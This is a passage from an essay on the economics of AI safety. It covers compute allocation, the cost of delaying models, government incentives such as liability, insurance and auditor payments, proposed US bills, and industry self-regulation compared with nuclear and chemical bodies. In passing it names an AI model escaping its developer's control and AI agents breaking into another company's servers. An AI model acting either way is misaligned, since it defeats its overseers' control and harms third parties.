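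Extra computing power has limited benefits for safety research. Gan assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety at its usual pace needs no dedicated computing power, and that quadrupling the share of computing power devoted to safety doubles the other half. A lab that quadruples this share for a year therefore learns only as much as it would in 18 months at the old share. If these assumptions are roughly right, labs gain more from extra time than from extra computing power.

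*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking extra computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. When customers give up a limited amount of service, mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Cutting capability research as well, under the same limit on lost services, lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point. These are large reductions for a change in budgets, but they still leave far more danger than the common rule that stretches the takeoff from 18 to 69 months.

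A fixed safety budget also provides less protection as development speeds up. Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which reports a finding from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If safety work continued at the same rate, each step in capability would get half as much of it. METR's assessment notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily tell whether safety work has kept up.

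### Restraint and the cost of delay

Safety budgets don't include restraint, such as pausing training or delaying a release. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026. Suppose a company delays a model by three months, and the model would have brought in $2 billion a month. The company has given up $6 billion for safety, over three times what the charitable funders expected to give in 2026, but its accounts show only lower sales. A ranking by safety budget alone would place it below a company that spent $100 million on safety research and released its model on time.

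The COVID-19 figure of 4% of GDP includes restraint, since it was mostly activity that people gave up. A fair comparison would add the value lost by delaying AI models to the roughly $10 billion of direct spending. Nobody has a good estimate of that value, because it depends on how fast companies would have moved without any concern for safety.

Delay can also lead to more deaths, which is why some of the cautious people in Jones's 2024 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, would accept a high risk of extinction if AI halved death rates. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could halve that number, each year of delay would mean about 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. Counting only lives, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

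Under this test, the right amount of restraint depends heavily on the size of the risk. If the total risk is 1%, a three-year delay loses more lives than it could save even if it removed the risk entirely. In Gan's model, the common rule delays the end of the takeoff by a little over four years and lowers the risk from 75% to well under 10%. The rule passes the test easily, and still passes if the starting risk is 25%. Counting years of life instead of lives would make delay look less harmful, since many of the people who die each year are old, unless AI could also give them many more years.

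*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a summary and extension of Jones's paper, adds the option of pausing the deployment of advanced AI to work on safety. It also allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. If medicine and incomes would improve anyway, people give up less by waiting.

### The view that little extra spending is needed

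Some people think that ordinary safety work is enough. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a version of this view. In this version, AI can pose an existential risk only through human frailty, so reducing the relevant kinds of frailty would reduce the risk. Society already has other reasons to reduce them, so on this view there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover.

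The paper calls the last step open to debate, and careless testing illustrates why. A company has ordinary reasons to test its models carefully, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, but the risk of break-ins and lawsuits justifies only a limited amount of care. In the model with v × ln G, suppose that preventing ordinary harm contributes 4 to society's v and preventing extinction contributes 6. A society that considers only ordinary harm stops at 4 units of effort, although the optimum is 10. The two levels of effort are close only if the risk of extinction adds little to v, so the argument is most convincing to people who already think that risk is very small.

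## Incentives governments can attach to safety contributions

A government can offer a developer a reward for contributing to safety or threaten it with a penalty for refusing. Either one is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, and it has to cover only the part of the cost that the developer doesn't get back. If a measure costs C and brings everyone together a benefit of V, and the developer's share of that benefit is F, the incentive must be at least

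C − F × V.

To make a safety contribution worthwhile for a firm, a government incentive has to cover the difference between the contribution's cost to the firm and the firm's own share of the benefit. If the contribution costs 20 and the firm receives 5% of a benefit of 100, the incentive has to cover 15. On a lane where a thousand households share the lighting, one household's payment doesn't change the light it receives, so the incentive has to cover the whole payment.

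A penalty must be larger if the government might not discover the refusal. If it discovers only 30% of refusals, the fine has to be 50 to cost 15 per refusal on average.

The condition also shows why it is so hard to induce one firm at a time to slow down. The firm with a $1 trillion stake would lose $100 billion by slowing down alone and gain $10 billion from lowering the risk by one percentage point, so it would need an incentive of $90 billion. Most of its loss comes from rivals overtaking it, so an incentive that slows every rival at once can be much smaller.

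### Who pays for the incentive

Someone must also fund and enforce the incentive. In the example with a cost of 20, suppose the remaining benefit of 95 goes to 19 other actors, who get 5 each. Together they would gain 80 by paying the developer 15, but none would pay 15 alone to gain 5. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. A government can solve it at home with taxes or industry fees, but states have no common tax collector.

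Rewards and penalties also differ in cost. If 20 developers each need a reward of 15, the government pays 300 when they all contribute. If a believable penalty gets them all to contribute instead, the government pays little beyond the cost of checking. Governments can save more by attaching conditions to things they already control, such as contracts and export licences.

| Instrument | What the developer stands to gain or lose | Proof needed | A way to game it |
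|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper or reserved computing power | Lower costs | Records of how it uses all its computing power | Relabel product work as safety research |
| Government contracts | Sales | Test results and audits | Give the government a safer version than other customers get |
| Chip export licences | Access to chips | Inspections and chip locations | Buy through another company |
| EU code of practice | Less paperwork and legal risk | Safety plans and reports to the AI Office | Write thorough documents about weak safeguards |
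| Liability | Compensation payments | Evidence of what caused the harm | Put risky work in a subsidiary with few assets |
| Compulsory insurance | The size of its premium | The insurer's inspections | Hide problems from the insurer |
| Rewards for vigilant auditors | A greater chance of getting caught | Faults that come to light later | Offer the auditor other work |
| Windfall sharing | Part of the winner's profits | Audited accounts | Move profits outside the agreement |

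### Cheaper computing power

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competition between developers of a dangerous technology, who divide their spending between performance and safety. When the developers are alike, a higher price for computing power improves safety if and only if performance scales faster than safety. The intuition is that developers buy less computing power when its price rises, which then reduces performance more than safety.

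If safety research gains little from extra computing power, as Gan assumes, raising the price of computing power might help. But in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, restricting computing power can make a concentrated industry less safe. A government would need to know how safety and capabilities research each respond to the price of computing power before choosing between a tax and a subsidy.

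In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes the chance of disaster arbitrarily low. Smaller subsidies are riskier. It is often better to give them to the more productive developer than to its rivals, and typically better to give them to a developer that thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do. But subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes everyone less safe. A government that wanted to back the most responsible company would therefore have to judge how much more responsible it was, and every company would have reason to exaggerate its concern for safety.

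Giving developers computing power reserved for safety research doesn't guarantee that they will do more of that research. Suppose a developer uses 5 of its 100 units for safety and receives another 5 on condition that it uses them for safety. It can move its own 5 to capability research, which leaves safety at 5 and raises capability research from 95 to 100. To prevent this, the government would have to set a condition on the developer's total safety effort, which requires access to all the developer's records.

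### Contracts and export licences

In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a quarter of that were profit, each firm would gain up to $50 million by meeting a safety condition attached to its contract. That would pay for a lot of testing, but it is far less than the $90 billion needed to make one firm slow down alone. The incentive is also weaker if the Pentagon wants the most capable model badly enough to waive the condition.

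A purchasing rule also needs a test that distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules because the blueprint's most important requirements, including a safety check before government purchases, depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Until those methods exist, a firm could win contracts by documenting its procedures well.

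Export licences are a more valuable incentive, since foreign developers can't easily compete without advanced chips. In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce approved chip sales to one company in the United Arab Emirates and another in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both companies met security and reporting requirements. The government could add requirements for testing models or reporting incidents.

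Smuggling weakens such conditions, because they work only if the buyer expects to lose the chips by violating them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that at congressional hearings in December 2026, members questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Amodei supports this bill and two others on competition with China.

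Threatening to withhold chips has the least influence on a country that doesn't expect to get them anyway. The United States could offer China more chips in return for safety commitments, but those chips would also help Chinese developers catch up. It is therefore hard to reward restraint by loosening export controls that exist to preserve a lead.

### Lighter duties for signatories in Europe

The European Union's AI law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, and the Commission may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Developers that don't sign must show by other means that they obey the law, and can expect more requests for information.

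The maximum fine for these developers is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with revenue of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion. If signing lowered the firm's yearly chance of that fine from 10% to 5%, it would reduce the firm's expected fines by $75 million a year, in addition to any savings on paperwork.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. The benefits of signing were evidently too small for Meta. But Meta still has the underlying duties, so the code doesn't have to make safety worthwhile by itself, as long as it makes one method of compliance easier than the others.

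### Liability and the amount of risky activity

Liability penalizes harm, so the government doesn't have to decide in advance which precautions a developer should take. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes an actor's care from its level of activity. For example, drivers can drive more carefully or drive fewer miles. Safety testing is a form of care, while restraint means less activity, and liability rules vary in how they affect each.

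A release might earn a developer 20 but cause expected harm of 30 to others even if the developer took every reasonable precaution. Under a fault-based rule, the careful developer owes nothing and goes ahead. Under strict liability, which makes developers pay whether or not they were careless, the developer expects to lose 10 and holds back. Strict liability can also discourage useful releases if much of their benefit goes to people who don't pay the developer.

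In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that AI companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI rules should not protect them from lawsuits. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US House of Representatives, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If courts applied this provision without requiring proof of carelessness, developers would have a stronger reason for restraint than under the rule Amodei prefers.

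Neither rule works well when the harm exceeds the developer's assets, because a firm can't lose more than it is worth. Lawyers call a firm in this position judgment-proof.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurer can penalise carelessness before an accident happens. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in insured damage, a premium covering the expected loss is $1 billion a year. If better containment halved that chance and the insurer cut the premium to match, the developer would save $500 million a year and would pay up to that much for it.

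But insurance also makes developers less careful because somebody else pays for their accidents, which is known as moral hazard. Trout, who works at an AI insurance company that didn't fund the research, examines when insurers more than offset this effect. Insurers can do this by charging careful firms less, inspecting developers, making them pay part of each loss, refusing cover and funding safety research. They fail when they underprice risk to win customers, or when firms respond by filling in checklists and hiding problems.

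Trout concludes that insurance has the most potential to reduce catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers. A disaster at one firm could damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power's. An insurer that covered every major developer would gain from preventing accidents at all of them, so it would have reason to fund research that no single developer would fund.

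The proposed mandate would therefore encourage the leading developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. The mandate would cover catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude and bar developers from insuring themselves through a wholly owned subsidiary. In a mutual, each developer also has a reason to watch the others because it helps pay for their accidents. But the insurer must estimate the chance of events that have never happened, and it can't pay for a catastrophe larger than its reserves.

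### Paying auditors to stay alert

In *Both eyes open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han study private regulators that check AI companies for the government. They compare a "bounty", which pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour, with a "vigilant" incentive, which pays it unless it misses such behaviour. Bounties destabilise the market for private regulators, while vigilant incentives can sustain it.

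In a simple example, a thorough inspection costs 3 and catches 90% of unsafe systems, while a careless one costs nothing and catches 20%. If only a tenth of systems are unsafe, a bounty of 10 earns a thorough inspector an average of 0.9 per inspection, which is less than the inspection costs. Thorough inspectors therefore leave the business because their work has helped make unsafe systems rare. A vigilant incentive of 10 earns the same inspector 9.9 per inspection, or 6.9 after costs.

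The careless inspector would still earn 9.2 in this example, since most of the systems it passes are safe. The government could correct this by planting known faults. If half of inspections contained a planted fault and all the other systems were safe, a thorough inspector would net 6.5 and a careless one 6. Bova and colleagues similarly conclude that private regulators need a watchful government regulator above them. They find that payments should not be too generous unless unsafe AI would do great harm to outsiders, because generous payments risk overregulation.

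### Sharing the windfall

Developers could also agree that whoever wins the race will give away much of its profit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. The clause makes losing less bad, because the winner keeps less and gives part of the prize to causes that the losers also value.

In the original model, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. If the winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize, and the teams consider a donation a fraction d as bad as a disaster, the clause reduces enmity to

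e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ × d).

Take the earlier race with enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3. If d is 0.2, so that the teams value a donation at 80% of winning the same money, the model gives these results, where a payoff of 1 means winning safely and keeping everything:

| Share given away | Chance of disaster | Winner's expected payoff | Each loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.30 | 0 |
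| 50% | 46% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0% | 0.84 | 0.64 |

Even the leader gains by giving away 80% of the prize, because without the clause it would probably cause a disaster and get nothing. More generally, Bova and colleagues find that firms join more readily when the race is more dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead.

The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no competitor can benefit from the safer race while keeping its own profits. But this also lets a single holdout block the agreement. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might also become powerful enough to ignore the courts.

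A government could get a similar effect by taxing enormous AI profits and spending the money on things every developer values. The tax wouldn't need unanimous consent, but it would reach only profits within the government's tax jurisdiction. A race against foreign developers would remain as dangerous as before unless their governments did the same.

### How the Montreal Protocol made joining worthwhile

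States can give one another an incentive to contribute by putting conditions on trade. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did this to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The ozone layer shields everyone from ultraviolet radiation, so each country could free-ride on the others' CFC cuts.

The United States had a strong reason to cut CFCs even if other countries did not. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that doing so would bring Americans about $1.4 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. In Olson's terms, this made the group of countries privileged. Other countries had less to gain, and production might have moved to those that stayed out.

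The treaty therefore required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later to stop selling to them. It also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. With the figures from the start, giving up CFCs costs a country 20 and brings it a benefit of 5, so it needs an incentive of 15. If it loses 0.5 in trade for each member that stops dealing with it, it loses only 5 when there are ten members, so it stays out. Once more than 30 countries have joined, it loses more by staying out than by joining. Each new member adds to the trade losses of the countries still outside.

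The treaty needed enough early members to start this process. It came into force only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for at least two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Members could also carry out the threat without losing much, since restricting trade protected their own industries from competitors that still used CFCs.

The treaty's trade restrictions made refusing to join expensive, and developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply, but China and India still held out. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay poorer countries' additional costs of switching, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every country in the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty.

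A few companies make most of the dangerous AI systems, and a few countries control the chips and machines needed to build them. Those countries could offer computing power or access to advanced models to countries that accept inspections, and refuse both to the rest.

But the differences are larger. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, but a developer that gives up a more capable model has no equally profitable replacement. The United States was among the countries most eager to cut CFCs, whereas the countries best placed to build advanced AI also have the most to gain from racing. Customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerators more easily than they can stop people from downloading a model.

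The speed of detection also matters. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The ozone layer could survive a delay of several years in catching the violation, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model a delay that long can make pacing impossible.

### What Congress was considering in December 2026

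American developers already submit models for review before release. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the Trump administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office. Opaque standards weaken the incentive to be careful. If approval is worth $6 billion to a developer, extra safety work that raises its chance of approval from 70% to 80% earns it $600 million on average, but the same work earns nothing if officials would approve the model 75% of the time either way.

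Three bills and an outline by Amodei would replace this system with legal duties. None of the bills had become law by early December.

| Proposal | What it requires | What happens to a developer that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | Risk assessments, outside tests, embedded evaluators and limits on pace | The government can block risky training |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Checks by independent organisations, without binding federal safety standards | The government can block dangerous models |
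| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | It can't release the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards and government evaluators inside the company | Civil penalties, lawsuits or a block on release |

All four mainly compel developers and offer no payment for doing more than the law requires. In September, Senator Adam Schiff, the sponsor of MONITOR, welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but said legislation must require them of every company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). A voluntary scheme would leave out the companies that most need monitoring.

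A duty still needs a penalty large enough to deter violations. A fine of a few million dollars would be small compared with the gains from winning the AI race. The power to block a model is a stronger deterrent because the penalty grows with the model's commercial value.

The most unusual element of the outline Amodei published in November is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. If every developer waited, the firm with the $1 trillion stake would keep its chance of winning, but a 90-day delay would still cost it about $25 billion if it discounted future profits at 10% a year. A one-percentage-point cut in risk would be worth $10 billion to the firm, so it would need an incentive of about $15 billion, compared with $90 billion if it slowed down alone. If the wait cut the risk by at least 2.5 points, the firm would welcome the rule without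 any incentive.

A developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as "much stronger". It might also secretly use a new model for research, so enforcing the wait depends on the embedded evaluators. Foreign developers would not have to wait. If they kept advancing at their previous pace, two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead over them.

SAFE goes further towards pacing than the other two bills. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the American center for AI standards limit how fast capabilities grow or what resources go into developing them. The center could also require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,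 2026). Apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, so they would take effect in the middle of 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

FRONTIER is weaker on developers but has a well-designed incentive for auditors. In the version introduced in the House of Representatives in July (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026), an auditor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer ignored. This closely resembles the vigilant incentive, since an auditor keeps earning as long as it doesn't miss a serious problem.

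Supporters of private auditors also hope the auditors will invent better tests. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues that funding the government center to run tests would not be enough because nobody yet knows how much testing makes a system safe. Licensing auditors would attract money and talent to the problem. But if good tests don't exist, the government will struggle to tell which auditors deserve a licence.

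### The risk that companies will write the rules

Large companies have the money and expertise to shape any of these incentives in their own favour. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

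Under the draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That bars direct bribes for good results, but an evaluator that reports too many problems may still lose the next contract. The draft would also override some state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. On this view, the danger of capture is that leading companies will get rules too weak to restrain them, whereas Sacks fears they will get rules strict enough to keep out competitors. In his November outline, Amodei asks for limits on pace and opposes most restrictions on state laws, so Hashim's complaint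 is harder to apply to it.

One reply to both fears is to take the decisions away from the companies. In a letter to the Senate in September, groups including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards (ARI, 2026). They also wanted mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. SAFE comes closest to this because government employees would do the testing. A developer could not choose its examiner, though officials can still hope for jobs in the industry.

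Another reply is to exempt small competitors. The July version of FRONTIER would require assessments by licensed auditors only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would have lighter duties, including publishing a safety plan and having an annual audit. These thresholds would make it hard to use the rules to keep a start-up out of the market.

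One weakness of the exemption is that the bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. As training gets cheaper, developers that spend less than $1 billion will be able to build models that only the largest companies can build today. Congress would have to pass another law to cover these developers.

Capture can also reduce an incentive's value without eliminating it. In the example at the start, the safety measure cost 20 and brought a benefit of 100. If lobbying halved the benefit, society would still gain 30. If the rule also kept out competitors and cost customers 40 in higher prices, society would lose 10.

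## Industry self-regulation and Ostrom's principles for governing commons

AI developers could also make and police their own rules without waiting for a government to set incentives. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many groups sharing fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems had done this successfully, some of them for centuries. She won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009 for this work.

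A common-pool resource is like a public good in that it is hard to keep people from using it, but each person's use leaves less for everyone else. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders would ruin a shared pasture, because each gets the whole gain from adding a cow and bears only part of the damage. Many readers concluded that a state or a private owner had to take charge. Ostrom replied that Hardin had described a pasture open to anyone, which is different from one whose users have agreed on rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts from the same distinction.

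### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps whose residents signed a document in 1483 setting up an association to manage their shared pastures and forests. A 1517 rule barred citizens from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Most winter hay came from a household's own land, so nobody could gain by rushing extra animals onto the common pasture. A local official fined people who exceeded the limit and kept half of each fine, which gave the official a personal incentive to enforce it.

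Ostrom compared lasting arrangements like Törbel's with others that had failed, and found eight principles that the lasting ones tended to share. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), which applies them to AI, lists them roughly as follows:

1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
2. Local fit: the rules suit the resource and the people who use it.
3. Collective choice: people affected by the rules can help change them.
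4. Monitoring: those who watch the resource and its users answer to the users.
5. Graduated penalties: punishment depends on how serious the offence is.
6. Dispute settlement: users can resolve conflicts quickly and cheaply.
7. Recognition: outside authorities respect the users' right to make rules.
8. Nested layers: when the resource is part of a larger system, small groups work within bigger ones.

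The fifth principle differs from the selective incentives in Olson's theory. In several of Ostrom's cases, the fine for a first offense was much smaller than what someone could gain by cheating, yet most people obeyed. Ostrom argued that people keep to a rule if they are confident that most others do too. Monitoring gives them that confidence, and a small fine reminds an offender that others are watching.

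The principles describe what successful groups had in common, so adopting them doesn't guarantee success. Ostrom's main cases were also small, involving 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on a resource within one country.

### What AI developers have in common

When a company trains a capable model, it doesn't leave less capability for others, the way catching fish leaves fewer for other fishers. Some of the inputs to AI are more like a common pool. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* considers shared training data, model weights and computing power. Computing power is limited in this way because two users can't run different jobs on the same chip at full speed. But rules for sharing these resources mainly determine who gets to use AI, and have less to do with whether it is safe.

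Public trust is a better candidate for a commons. Voters, customers and governments tolerate some risk from AI, and one developer's disaster could use up tolerance that all the others rely on. Trout compares this to nuclear power. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania slowed the growth of the whole American industry. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, nearly all of Japan's reactors shut down for years, including those of uninvolved companies.

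Suppose there are six developers, and a serious accident costs the one responsible 30 and each of the others 10 in lost business. A precaution that costs 0.6 a year would lower one developer's yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. On average, it saves that developer 0.3 a year and the other five a total of 0.5, so the developer won't pay for it alone. If all six take the precaution, each is 0.2 a year better off. Any harm to people outside the industry would strengthen the case for the precaution.

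In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King measured how much an accident at one American chemical company hurt the stock prices of others. This harm grew after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, and shrank after the industry set up a programme to regulate itself.

Trust is a shared resource only to the extent that outsiders can't tell which developers are careful. If customers could tell, an accident at a careless developer might even bring a careful one more business. Publishing test results for each developer would therefore reduce the need for collective rules, much as fencing a pasture into private plots would.

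Companies can also protect their shared reputation by hiding problems. Trout describes how the owner of the Three Mile Island plant sued the manufacturer. As damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge, other plant owners pressed them to settle out of court, and they did. The industry's interest in being trusted therefore differs from the public's interest in safety. The two interests also differ for the worst risks, because concern for its reputation gives a company no reason to prevent a catastrophe that it expects nobody to survive.

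### The Frontier Model Forum

The AI industry's main body for cooperating on safety is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that several leading developers founded in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate those models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that members may use what they receive only for safety and security.

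| Principle | The Forum's arrangements | How far they meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Six members and published entry criteria | Partly, since other frontier developers are outside |
| Local fit | Three defined kinds of information and a list of permitted uses | Well |
| Collective choice | A board of members' representatives | Well for members, but the public has no vote |
| Monitoring | Applicants must show evidence of their safety work | Weakly, with no published check on what members hold back |
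| Graduated penalties | None published | Not visibly |
| Dispute settlement | None published | Not visibly |
| Recognition | Legal protections for sharing, but uncertainty about antitrust law | Partly |
| Nested layers | Members' separate channels to government, and plans to share with non-members | Partly |

The Frontier Model Forum has fairly demanding entry criteria. According to the Forum's *Membership*, a developer must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models, publish guidelines for managing them and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. It must also help fund the Forum for at least three years. These criteria exclude developers that take safety lightly, even though members have most reason to fear accidents by those developers.

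The boundaries also change from one agreement to the next. The White House Accord includes xAI and Nvidia but not Amazon or Microsoft. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that agreed in early December to ten principles drafted after a meeting with King Charles III. An AI developer can join only the agreements with few demands, whereas everyone who grazed a cow in Törbel belonged to the same association.

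Monitoring is the Forum's most serious weakness. Suppose that reporting a flaw lowers a member's payoff by 3, because it reveals something to competitors, and raises the payoff of each of the other five members by 2. If every member reports one flaw, each gains 10 from the others' reports and loses 3 from its own, a net gain of 7. A member that reports nothing while the others report still gains the full 10. The Forum limits sharing to members, so it could threaten to expel a silent member, which would then lose the 10. But the others can't easily tell whether that member is hiding a flaw or hasn't found one.

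Penalties could make this problem worse if they punished companies for the flaws they report. The Forum argues that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to regulators, lawsuits or competitors. That is a good reason to penalize companies for concealing flaws rather than for reporting them. An auditor with access to members' internal records could check for concealment.

Members say the agreement has already helped. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that they have exchanged information about security flaws, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and safety procedures. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much members share or withhold.

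Government recognition is also incomplete. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that companies need clear guidance on what they can share under antitrust and export control law. Meserole also wanted clarity about when the government might publish information that companies give it voluntarily.

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

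American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. In his book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes annual meetings at which chief executives learned one another's grades, so a bad grade embarrassed an executive in front of peers.

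The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the mid-1990s. This decline was not due to INPO alone, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident. But Trout considers INPO an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

Embarrassment did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not change. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, which also reached the commission, and the company's top two executives left. Without a regulator that could close the plant, the owner might have continued to ignore its peers.

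The industry's mutual insurer also accepts only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. A poor inspection can therefore raise an operator's premiums long before the commission considers closing its plant. Together, these arrangements form a system of graduated penalties much like the one Ostrom described, from a private warning to the loss of a licence.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in the United States in 1989. The trade association required its members to adopt six codes containing 106 management practices. In the early years, companies reported their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association did not expel members that fell behind.

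In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members of the Responsible Care program with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some results suggested that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from a better image. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

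The industry did get cleaner overall. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A defender of the programme replied that the industry had since modernised it and added mandatory security measures with outside verification. King and Lenox's result therefore applies to the programme's early version.

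Later work found more mixed results even for the early programme. In 2013 the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a separate study, they found that membership cut the accident rate by about 69%. One explanation is that an explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry's reputation, whereas a steady release of chemicals rarely does. If so, the companies protected their reputation because it was a resource they shared.

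This would also explain how one company's accident could come to do less damage to the others even though members' emissions fell no faster than non-members'. An AI industry body might similarly prevent embarrassing incidents, such as agents breaking into another company's servers, but do less about dangers that attract little attention until it is too late.

Companies that stay out of an industry programme can share in the better reputation it brings without paying for it. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* followed chemical companies for ten years and nevertheless found evidence that they took part to keep a generally beneficial programme going, not to get benefits reserved for members. This fits Olson's idea of a privileged group, in which a few large companies gain enough to support an institution while others free-ride, although keeping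 a programme going costs much less than changing how a factory runs.

### A small group in a fast race

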